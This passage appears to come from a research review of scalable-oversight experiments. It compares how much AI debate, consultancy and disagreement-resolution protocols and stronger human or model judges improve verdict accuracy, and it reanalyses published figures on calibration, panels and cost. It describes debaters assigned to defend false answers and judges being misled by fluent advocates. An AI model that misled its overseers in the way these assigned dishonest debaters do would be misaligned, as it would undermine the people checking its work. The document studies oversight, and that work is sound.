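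The 2026 results give some indirect evidence. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20B to reason before answering, yet it did much less of its own checking in Elasky and colleagues' debates, where a critic was present, than in consultancy.

A larger judge didn't help much either. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B solves 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than Qwen3.5-35B. But when both judged the same debates, the larger model's macro-F1 was 0.4 points higher with the original prompt and 0.8 points lower with the simpler one. Both differences are too small to mean much. The smaller judge was already scoring close to the critic, which is a copy of the larger judge, so the larger judge had little to add. A judge from a different developer, with different weaknesses, might have caught errors that both missed.

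Some of the differences between newer judges come from what they know before the debate. The commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges already knew most of the answers, so comparing their final accuracy would mostly measure subject knowledge. To measure how well they judge, researchers would need questions that none of them can answer alone, or at least a record of each judge's answers before the debate.

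## How much human judges differ and what helps them

Most oversight proposals depend on people at some stage, but researchers have compared model judges far more carefully than human ones. In an early experiment in 2022, Bowman and colleagues let participants chat with an unreliable language model. People working alone got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the reading questions right. The model alone got about two thirds right on each task, and people who could chat with it got about three quarters right, so they must have caught some of the model's mistakes, often on questions they would have failed without it.

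Those scores exclude the best performer on each task, whereas Khan and colleagues removed the judges who seemed weakest. Such exclusions change the results more when people's performance varies more.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

To cut their 30 judges to 21, Khan and colleagues relied on agreement between judges and the quality of their explanations. Agreement is a sensible substitute for an answer key only if most of the group is usually right. Suppose a judge is right with probability a, the others are right with probability q, and their verdicts are independent. The judge then agrees with another judge with probability

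aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If the other judges are right 80% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy agrees with them 74% of the time and one with 60% accuracy only 56% of the time, so agreement rates identify the better judge. If the others are right 50% of the time, both judges agree with them half the time. If the others are right only 40% of the time, the better judge agrees with them less often (42% against 48%), and screening by agreement removes the better judge.

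The human judges in those reading experiments were right well over half the time with either protocol, so the screen probably worked. The screen would be risky on a subject where most people hold the same mistaken belief. Grading the explanations gives some protection, but only if the graders don't share the mistake.

### How far apart judges are

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the best two of the 19 judges got all 36 of their human debates right, and the top half were each right at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% for all judges together. Luck explains part of this difference, because the 154 human debates came to only about eight per judge, and a judge with 84% accuracy gets eight out of eight right about a quarter of the time.

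Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates skill from chance. It gives each judge a general skill level and an adjustment for each kind of session. The table converts the published estimates into accuracies. Its weaker and stronger judges are one standard deviation below and above average, so about two thirds of judges should fall between them.

| Session | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
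|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% |

Judges differed least in human debates and most in consultancies with GPT-4, where a weaker judge was close to guessing and a stronger one was almost always right. A stronger judge would therefore have raised accuracy by about 11 points in human debates and 45 in GPT-4 consultancies. These figures are rough because each setting had between 76 and 154 sessions and no judge had many of them. But the pattern makes sense, because a judge in a consultancy needs skill to draw the truth out of one person or model, whereas in a debate the opponent does much of this.

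The skill seems to have consisted of tactics recorded in the notes from the team's feedback sessions. Judges advised each other to ask for more text around a quote the consultant had given, and to present the case for the opposite answer and see how the consultant responded. With GPT-4, they recommended asking for a summary of the whole story, because the model often revealed the right answer even when it was defending the wrong one. Judges who discovered this would do very well against GPT-4, while others might learn little from it, which may be why judges differed so much with that model. The trick may not work on a newer model.

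### Judges' mistakes, and practice

Human judges got about 24 of the human debates wrong, and Michael and colleagues tagged each error with one or more causes. The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of these debates. The dishonest debater exploited a mistaken intuition in 29%, and the judge misread the question in 17%.

A third of the wrong verdicts came from judges ending the debate too soon. They either decided after one round or changed their minds and ended the debate before anyone could answer their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. If that had corrected every such verdict, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, but this is an upper limit because many of these debates had other problems. The extra round would be a change to the protocol that makes up for a weakness in the judges.

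The judges had a lot of practice. They learned the right answer after every session, filled in a form about what had gone wrong, and later met regularly to discuss failures. But every judge got this feedback, so there was no comparison group. The judges were also already experienced when the regular meetings began, and the mix of sessions changed over the months. The study therefore shows how well practised judges can do, but not how much the practice helped.

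There is even less evidence on whether more time helps judges. Judges in the reading experiments could usually take as long as they liked, and people probably spend longer on hard cases, so comparing quick verdicts with slow ones would be weak evidence either way.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the QuALITY experiments had no reason to prefer either answer, but judges in real oversight often would. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore tested people with strong views about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 candidates and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

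GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did all the arguing and had access to reference sources. Each debate or consultancy had three rounds and took about 11 minutes, and the judge could ask questions. Judges answered before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
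| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups of judges about 7 points above their starting accuracy. The paper's abstract reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The gap was wide because consultancy made them less accurate.

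The losses in accuracy came from consultants who defended a false answer to judges who had started with the true one. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges in that position kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptical ones. Across all consultancies, 22.9% of mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 8.6% in debates. Holding the accepted view evidently gave judges little protection against a single fluent advocate for a false claim.

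Rahman and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two groups after a debate. The judges' beliefs seem to have mattered little at that point, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Five experiments on unfamiliar science

The experiments by Carro and colleagues covered ten scientific and technological developments that, unlike COVID-19, not everyone had heard of. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft have or have not been built. They then chose between two specific statements on the same subject and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they answered again.

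About 690 people took part in five experiments, and 507 remained after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice. The five conditions were consultancy, debate alone, and debate followed by a discussion among people, a discussion with two AI models, or a question on a different part of the same subject.

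The table compares people with Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers instructed to hold the true or the false general belief.

| Judge and general belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, true belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| People, false belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92.0% → 75.0% |
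| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

People who began with the false belief gained the most from debate, while the model with the false belief became slightly more wrong. In debates, 20.7% of people changed from a wrong answer to the right one and 4.4% changed the other way. In consultancies, 20.0% changed from wrong to right and 22.5% from right to wrong.

The evidence that debate made human judges more accurate is weaker than the paper's title implies. The plain debate group gained 16 points, the most of the three debate groups, but it started at 41.3%, about ten points below every other group. The other two debate groups read the same kind of debate before their discussions and improved by 11 points (from 52.0% to 63.0%) and 4 points (from 50.5% to 54.3%), but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. After the sessions, the plain debate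 group was 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Debate probably helped, since accuracy rose in all three groups, but perhaps by closer to 10 points than 16.

The comparison with models also needs care, because a person who believes that supersonic aircraft never flew has usually not heard of them, while a model has the correct information and has been instructed to believe otherwise. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have given models contradictory instructions, since it asked them both to keep to an assigned view and to give it up for good reasons. When it was assigned no belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time after debates, far more often than any group of people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn from a debate on an unfamiliar subject than that models can't.

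The subject matter was not very demanding. The researchers wrote the statements without having specialists check them, and the difficulty came from not knowing a fact rather than from having to follow a long argument.

What people learned may have carried over to related questions. People who read a debate on one part of a subject and then answered a question about another part were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their first question. But the rise was not significant, and the two questions were different.

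### Confidence

A judge who knows when they are unsure can be useful even if their accuracy is modest, because someone can set the doubtful verdicts aside. In several of the experiments, judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy.

Michael and colleagues measured judges' calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.11 for final verdicts in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. In debates, judges were somewhat underconfident up to about 90% confidence and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% sure in a debate, they were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues also found their human judges better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, and debate led to higher accuracy at every confidence cut-off they tried.

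Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Their judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Someone who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy. Carro and colleagues similarly found that consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell.

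Keeping only the confident verdicts after debates worked fairly well. In the October 2026 experiments, accuracy was 61.3% over all verdicts and 75.0% over the 27.6% with a confidence of at least 85. Someone labelling training data could accept losing the rest if questions were plentiful, but the dropped questions would tend to be the hard ones, for which oversight matters most.

Judges who start out less confident may also benefit more from debate. Among judges of COVID-19 claims who began with low confidence, final accuracy was 76.7% with debate and 56.4% with consultancy. Among the most confident judges, the gap was 7 percentage points. People with low initial confidence also gained slightly more from debate in the 2026 experiments, but that difference could be due to chance.

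### Panels

Carro and colleagues present voting as the most accurate option for people. The accuracy of a majority vote of three rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers simulated these votes by forming 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate.

Most of that 19-point gain arises because a majority vote pushes accuracy away from 50%. If each judge is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If individual accuracy rises from 45% to 60%, the panel's accuracy rises from 43% to 65%, a gain of 22 points instead of 15. The vote adds those 7 extra points without any judge learning more from the debate.

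The right baseline for a panel is single judges after the debate, who were right about 61% of the time in the same set of experiments. Compared with them, voting added perhaps one point and weighting by confidence perhaps four. With 72 groups, the margin of error on the panel's accuracy is about 11 points, too wide to tell whether either method helped.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other kind of group, one person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Human accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could also be due to chance.

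Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% in groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where some copies held the true belief and some the false one. Copies in the minority gave way 54% of the time, whether or not they were right. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels of different models with different assigned personalities. The researchers changed the models and the personalities together, so either could be the cause. Copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, and people drawn from one profession or one website may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

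### People and models as judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges the COVID-19 claims. After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. When GPT-4o played one of the human judges, taking on that person's age, politics and COVID-19 views, its accuracy was 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters knew whom it was playing.

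Oddly, GPT-4o was eight points more accurate when it played a person, often a sceptical one, than when it judged as itself. The comparison can't show that GPT-4o weighs arguments better than people do, because it had probably read about these claims in training. When it played a particular person, it gave the same verdict as that person in 66% of debates, slightly less often than when it judged as itself (68%). So a model judge, even one given a person's profile, poorly predicts which mistakes that person will make.

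### Measuring a judge's ability

These studies selected judges, let them practise, paid them for accuracy or ranked them, and combined their votes. It is hard to find a controlled comparison in which judges of different measured ability decide the same debates, or in which researchers raise some judges' ability and leave the rest alone. Without one, nobody can say how many points a better human judge would add to accuracy.

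*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments in which explanations from a language model made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing errors. In other experiments it cites, making people think for themselves reduced their reliance on AI more than giving them explanations did. Asking judges for their own answer before a debate may have a similar effect. Carro and Rahman and their colleagues did this, but to measure beliefs, and they had no group that skipped this step. The deliberation paper also treats a person's reliability in checking a claim as depending on effort, expertise and how demanding the check is. Its simulations used a model in place of the human, so they don't measure any of these.

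A direct test would not need to be very large. Estimating one judge's accuracy to within 10 points takes about 50 to 60 verdicts, and telling a group with 80% accuracy from one with 90% takes about 200 independent verdicts from each. The 21 judges in the main test by Khan and colleagues averaged about 45 verdicts each over two protocols, which is almost enough to rank them. But without verdicts from the nine people dropped beforehand, the test can't show whether the screening found better judges. A sounder design would keep everyone, measure each person on one set of debates, and then compare strong and weak judges on a new set. To test whether ability can be raised, the researchers could give a random half of the judges the kind of feedback that Michael and colleagues gave all of theirs.

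## The two kinds of gain measured on one scale

Better protocols have so far raised accuracy more than better judges have when the baseline is a judge with no help, but by about the same amount when the baseline is consultancy. Both comparisons rest mainly on the hidden-text study by Khan and colleagues, one of the few to give accuracies for both model and human judges with no help, with consultancy and with debate. The papers don't report the averages, interactions and log-odds below, which are calculated from their published figures.

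### Khan's six accuracies

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Judge gain (people minus model) | 12 points | 24 points | 12 points |

Switching from consultancy to debate raises accuracy by 22 points for the model judge and 10 points for human judges. Compared with no help, debate raises accuracy by 28 points for both.

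If a team switches from a model judging consultancies to people judging debates, accuracy rises by 34 points. If it changes the protocol first, the protocol adds 22 points and the judge adds 12. If it changes the judge first, the judge adds 24 and the protocol adds 10. Averaged over the two orders, the protocol adds 16 points and the judge adds 18, a difference too small to be meaningful at this level of precision.

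If the team instead starts with a model that gets no help, accuracy rises by 40 points, of which 28 come from the protocol and 12 from the judge in either order. In log-odds, averaged over the two orders, the judge also gets more credit than the protocol when the team starts from consultancy (0.97 against 0.86), and the protocol gets more when it starts from no help (1.41 against 0.66).

The starting point matters this much because a lone consultant raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6. If consultancy is treated as having no protocol, people's skill at questioning a consultant counts as part of the gain from a stronger judge, whereas if the starting point is no help at all, much of it counts as part of the gain from the protocol.

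The choice of baseline also affects whether better protocols and stronger judges look like complements or substitutes. The interaction in this table is the protocol gain for human judges minus the protocol gain for the model judge.

| From | Measure | Gain for the model | Gain for people | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Percentage points | 22 | 10 | −12 |
| Consultancy | Share of errors removed | 48% | 45% | −2 points |
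| Consultancy | Log-odds | 0.99 | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| No help | Percentage points | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| No help | Share of errors removed | 54% | 70% | +16 points |
| No help | Log-odds | 1.23 | 1.59 | +0.35 |

In the same experiments, how the gains from better protocols and better judges combine depends on the baseline. When gains are measured from consultancy, the two are substitutes on all three measures, though only barely on the share of errors removed. When gains are measured from a judge with no help, they add together in percentage points and are complements on the other two measures.

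Neither description is secure, because the accuracies come from different sets of questions, and the set for unaided people had only 24. Combining the rough margins of error for the four accuracies gives the 12-point interaction a margin of 8 to 24 points, depending on how independent the verdicts were. The result measured from no help is even weaker. If unaided people's true accuracy were 70%, which is within the wider margin for so few questions, their gain from debate would be 1.15 in log-odds, below the model's 1.23, and the result would change from complements to substitutes.

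The judge gain is also particular to these people, a screened and well-practised group.

### Giving the judge the text

A model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, 44.5 points above the unaided model. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points. In log-odds, the first gain is about twice the second (2.59 against 1.23). The model with the story was also slightly more accurate than people judging debates (88%), although the margins of error overlap.

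Debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between the unaided model and the model given the story. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern on their hidden-text tasks, so neither better protocols nor stronger judges have matched direct access to the evidence.

For people the share looks like 97%, but the ceiling there is the 89% that QuALITY's own readers scored, which is probably too low.

### The studies side by side

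Gains in the table are in percentage points of accuracy, or in points of macro-F1 where marked F1. A blank cell means the study gives no figure for that kind of gain.

| Study | Task | Change of protocol | Protocol gain | Change of judge | Judge gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden text | Consultancy to debate | +22 model, +10 people | Model to people | +24 consultancy, +12 debate |
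| Khan and colleagues | Hidden text | No help to debate | +28 model, +28 people | Model to people | +12 no help, +12 debate |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hidden text | Consultancy to debate | +10 | Weaker to stronger person (fitted estimate) | +26 consultancy, +11 debate |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Hidden text | Consultancy to debate | −2 | Weaker to stronger person (fitted estimate) | +45 consultancy, +30 debate |
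| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Hidden text | No arguments to two opening statements | +5.9 untrained judge, +10.7 trained judge | Untrained to trained model | −0.2 no arguments, +4.6 with arguments |
| Self-play experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Hidden text | Single consultancy to debate | +9.0 | | |
| Self-play experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Hidden text | Double consultancy to debate | +0.3 easier questions, +3.7 harder | | |
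| Kenton and colleagues | Hidden text | No help to debate | Positive except for the weakest judge, sizes only in charts | Weaker to stronger model | Mostly positive, sizes only in charts |
| Kenton and colleagues | Visible text | No help to debate | Small, none or negative, sizes only in charts | Weaker to stronger model | Mostly positive, sizes only in charts |
| Elasky and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B debaters | Visible, programs | Consultancy to debate | +14.0 F1 smaller judge, +3.3 F1 larger judge | Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.5-122B | +11.3 F1 consultancy, +0.4 F1 debate |
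| Elasky and colleagues, two weaker pairings | Visible, programs | Consultancy to debate | +1.4 F1 and −0.2 F1 | | |
| Elasky and colleagues, two pairings | Visible, puzzles | Consultancy to debate | +14.0 F1 and +15.7 F1 | | |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | Consultancy to debate | +10.1 people | People to GPT-4o | −0.3 debate |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science | Before to after debate | +16 people, +5.6 GPT-5.2, −6.3 Claude Sonnet 4 | People to GPT-5.2 | +44 before debate, +33 after |

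The Qwen row is the cleanest comparison of protocol and judge, because both judges read the same transcripts. Averaged over the two orders in which the protocol and judge can be changed, the protocol accounts for about 9 points of macro-F1 and the judge for about 6. With the simpler judge prompt, these figures fall to about 5 and 2.

But this is one of the pairings where the critic helped. Elasky and colleagues tried a similar swap on their smallest pairing, where debate had not helped, but they left out the results because the replacement judge kept degenerating into repeated text. So the protocol's lead comes from a case that favours it, and it is unknown what a better judge would have added in the two pairings where the protocol brought no gain.

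### Why the sizes don't compare directly

A change of judge has no natural unit. An experimenter can make the gain from a better judge larger by starting with a worse one. The table also mixes a change of species, a change of model size and a short course of training, so its steps aren't equal in size. In consultancy, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with a model of 3.5 times as many parameters raised macro-F1 by 11.3 points, and deleting four instructions from the smaller judge's prompt raised it by 8.2. Doing both raised it by 12.8, so the two changes mostly fixed the same problem. If the experiment had started from the simpler prompt, the larger judge would have added only 4.6 points.

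The gain from a stronger judge can also come from what the judge already knows. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was 44 points more accurate than people before a debate and 33 points more accurate after it.

Weak baselines inflate the measured gain from protocols. In the self-play experiment, debate lost nearly all of its lead on the easier questions when compared with double consultancy, the strongest baseline there according to *Confirmation bias*. Khan and colleagues didn't test double consultancy, so some of their 22-point and 10-point gains may come simply from judges hearing both sides.

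The same weakness can inflate the judge gain. In every row of the table that gives judge gains under both consultancy and debate, the gain is larger under consultancy, though the three model judges that Khan and colleagues compared showed the reverse. Replacing consultancy with a stronger baseline would therefore often shrink both the protocol gain and the judge gain, and it isn't clear which would shrink more. Some studies use debate as the baseline, so their results can't go in the same column as gains over consultancy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, for example, reports a gain of 6.3 points over debate with the weakest judges and losses with stronger ones.

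Judges start at different distances from their accuracy ceilings. In Khan's experiments, the model was 38.5 points more accurate when it read the story than when it judged consultancy, and debate closed 22 points of that gap, or 57%. Debate raised people's accuracy by 10 points over consultancy, which closed 91% of their gap if their ceiling was 89%, but only 45% if it was 100%. Which judge closed more of its gap therefore depends on the ceiling for people, which nobody measured.

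Macro-F1 also isn't the probability of a correct verdict, so it can't be converted to log-odds, and a 14-point gain in macro-F1 isn't equivalent to a 14-point gain in accuracy. The Qwen results can be ranked against each other but not against Khan's.

### What each lever costs

Cost would be a more useful unit than accuracy points, since a developer has to pay whether it improves the protocol or the judge. The papers report only some of their costs, so most of the cost figures here are reconstructed from their methods.

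A three-round debate with best-of-16 selection needs six arguments. Each takes 16 drafts and 16 ratings, which makes 192 model calls per debate, most of them for choosing arguments. The true number may have been as high as 384, because Khan and colleagues generated three candidates for each draft in case some broke the word limit. A consultancy takes half as many calls. The verdicts add only two more, one for each order of the answers.

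A protocol may not need this many calls. The model judge was most accurate after one or two rounds, and a one-round debate takes 64 calls instead of 192. In the main setup of Kenton and colleagues, a debate takes about 31 calls: four drafts and one selection for each of six arguments, plus the verdict. One round without selection takes three. Neither cutting the debate to one round nor dropping selection substantially lowered accuracy on its own. Their study used about 5 million calls on 1,152 questions, or about 4,300 per question across all judges, protocols and variations.

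Changes to the judge are often much cheaper.

| Change | Extra cost per question | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy to debate, three rounds, best of 16 | About 96 to 192 model calls | +22 points |
| Three verdicts from the model judge instead of one, in both answer orders | 4 calls | +4 points in debate, none in consultancy |
| Four worked examples in the model judge's prompt | No extra calls, up to 6,400 more tokens of transcript per verdict | +6 points in debate |
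| Model judge to a trained person, in debate | At least 9 minutes of the person's time | +12 points |
| One person to as many as six, in debate | Up to 45 minutes or more of people's time | +7 to +10 points |

Voting and worked examples raise accuracy far more per call than debate does. But they supplement debate rather than replace it, since the same extra votes slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy.

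The time for people is an average. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts in over a thousand hours, or at least nine minutes per verdict. When they pooled up to six people's verdicts on a question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A simple majority of three to five independent judges would reach a similar accuracy (96% to 99%), which suggests that people's mistakes overlapped much less than those in the model's repeated verdicts. The researchers couldn't tell whether pooling had corrected the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters' bad arguments. With 47 questions, the difference between 95% and 98% is one or two questions.

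The programming problems give the best comparison of the two approaches when each uses one call to the large model, Qwen3.5-122B. If the large model replaces the small judge and reads the answer without a critique, macro-F1 rises from 0.661 to 0.801. If it instead writes one critique for the small judge to read, macro-F1 rises to 0.846, which is 4.5 points higher but takes one more call to the small model. The small judge with a critique also does better with the simpler prompt, scoring 0.847 against 0.788 for the large judge.

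Another reason to prefer the critique here is that a separate judge can check the critic's objection. The critic and the large judge were both copies of the model that had written the programs, and a developer who could trust that model to judge its own programs would hardly need oversight.

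## Whether protocol gains grow or shrink as judges get stronger

In the Qwen programming debates, two judges of different strength read the same transcripts, and the critic helped the weaker judge far more than the stronger one. Few other experiments varied both the judge and the protocol. In those that did, the strongest judges usually gained little from a better protocol. The weakest judges gained nothing from debate, but they gained a lot from a format in which the models settled most disputes before the judge decided.

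### Four judges, the same debaters

Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate before four judges. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone.

| Judge | Visible text | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Debate worse | Debate no better |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Debate better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Debate better |
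| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Debate worse | Debate better |

When judges could see the text, the results fit the view that a protocol helps only judges who can check the help and still need it. Gemma 7B probably couldn't check it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro probably didn't need it. When the text was hidden, the protocol didn't lower the strongest judge's accuracy, because even a judge as capable as the debaters hadn't read the article. The judges and debaters were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the tasks.

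The gain for mid-strength judges is small and uncertain. If accuracy was around 70% and the two sets of verdicts were independent, a p-value of 0.037 on 640 questions corresponds to a gain of about 5 points, and a p-value of 0.1 to about 4. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro performed about equally well as judges, and debate may have had a similar effect on both.

Gemini 1.5 Pro may have lost accuracy because the debate misled it, and not just because it had no use for the help. It was the most accurate of the four judges when answering alone, so it had the most right answers to change, and one debater always had to argue for the wrong answer.

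The direction of the trend depends on the baseline, as it did with Khan and colleagues' figures. When the arguing model could choose its own answer, the strongest judge was about as accurate with open debate as with open consultancy on the visible tasks, while weaker judges were less accurate with open debate. Debate's disadvantage therefore shrank as the judge improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually chose the right answer, so a weak judge did well by believing it, and an opponent gave that judge reasons to doubt. On the questions that the model got wrong, the opponent helped weak judges a lot.

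### Letting the models settle the dispute

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with its cooperative format, disagreement resolution, which works as follows.

1. Two strong models answer a multiple-choice question separately. The researchers keep the question only if the models disagree and one of them is right.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every point of conflict and says which side has the stronger case on each.
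3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning in four to six steps and states its confidence as low, medium or high. Both do this at the same time, so neither sees the other's new answer.
4. They repeat this until their answers match, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads both final positions and is told whether the models agree. It can accept a shared answer or overrule it.

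In one example, the task is to find the intermediate result that leads to 24, using 3, 3, 7 and 7 once each. The correct option is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o starts with 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 3/7. In the first turn each persuades the other, so they swap answers, and in the second they swap back. In the third, Claude finds that GPT-4o's route, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out one of the 7s. Claude keeps 3/7, GPT-4o switches to it and the judge accepts it. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn, both models would have agreed on 6 and the discussion would have ended.

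The researchers used 620 contested questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in more than 100 subjects). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed 367 of them, and two open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, discussed the other 253. In the debates, the models had to defend their original answers for five rounds. The researchers also tried double consultancy, in which each model wrote five rounds of argument without seeing the other's.

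On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. The table shows these averages separately for the two main judges, with each combination of question set and model pair weighted equally.

| Judge | Alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.3% | 54.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 59.4% | 51.7% | 62.2% |
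| Judge gain | −1.5 points | +4.8 points | +5.0 points | +0.2 points |

GPT-4o-mini was no better than Gemma at answering these questions alone, but it was about 5 points better at choosing between two models' arguments. Disagreement resolution improved on debate by 15.2 points for Gemma and 10.4 for GPT-4o-mini, so the better judge gained less and lost almost all of its advantage.

The gain from a stronger judge disappears because the judge has almost no questions left to decide. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models ended up disagreeing on only 12 of 619 questions. A perfect judge would have got about six more of those right than a judge guessing at random, adding about one point to overall accuracy. In debate, where every question reaches the judge undecided, the same improvement in the judge would add 50 points.

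The judge was also told to check that shared answers were sound, but it accepted at least 99.5% of them, so the protocol in effect replaced the judge. GPT-4o-mini's final answer was wrong on 229 questions, which means more than 200 of the 607 shared answers must have been wrong.

### Ranking the judges

The researchers also grouped judges into three tiers of ability, adding GPT-4 as a third judge for the questions that GPT-4o and Claude had discussed. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest tier, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger tiers. They suggest that a strong judge can learn from the conflict in a debate, while a weak one finds it easier to confirm an agreed answer.

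The tiers are less informative than they look, because they come from ranking the judges separately on each question set by how well they did alone. On GPQA, Gemma ranked above GPT-4o-mini because it got 33 of 126 questions right and GPT-4o-mini got 31. On SuperGPQA the order was reversed. So the "weakest judge" is not always the same model, and a difference of two questions could move a judge from one tier to another.

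The tier figures suggest that GPT-4 caused the reversal. On this pair's questions, disagreement resolution beat debate by 4.3 points across the two smaller judges. If each tier gives equal weight to the three question sets, the gap can average near zero across all three tiers only if GPT-4 was about 9 points more accurate with debate than with disagreement resolution. That would make sense if GPT-4 was good enough to decide disputes itself, but the evidence comes from one judge and one pair of models.

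### What 62.1% should be compared with

The 12.9-point lead over debate is large partly because debate did badly. Exactly one of the two disputed answers was right, so a judge picking between them at random would score 50%, slightly more than the judges scored with debate. Judges scored only 19.6% alone, but they then had to choose from all the options. Debate's apparent gain of about 30 points over no help is no more than the judges would have gained from being told which two answers to consider and guessing between them.

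Double consultancy, in which the models advise independently, is a harder baseline to beat. Judges using it were right 57.0% of the time, which reduces the lead of disagreement resolution to about 5 points. Always following the model that was right more often would have scored 64.6%, with no discussion and no judge. A developer could identify that model by testing both on questions with known answers.

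The two pairs of models gave different results.

| Models | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Always follow the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |

With GPT-4o and Claude, cooperation was worse than independent advice or trusting Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude had the right answer on 63.6% of the contested questions, but after the discussion the judges were right on only about 38%. With GLM and Kimi, cooperation was better than every alternative, though only 2.7 points better than following Kimi.

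A second test gives better support to disagreement resolution. The researchers dropped questions at random until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that always siding with one model would score about 50%. Averaged over the same combinations, disagreement resolution scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%. The discussion therefore gave the judges some information beyond how often each model was right. The choice of judge again made no difference in disagreement resolution, where both scored 58.8%, whereas in debate GPT-4o-mini was 3 points ahead.

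The pairs differ because the models switch answers differently. Switching helps only if a model drops wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. The paper reports how often each model kept or dropped right and wrong answers, and the rates below are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Dropped a right answer | Dropped a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
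| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

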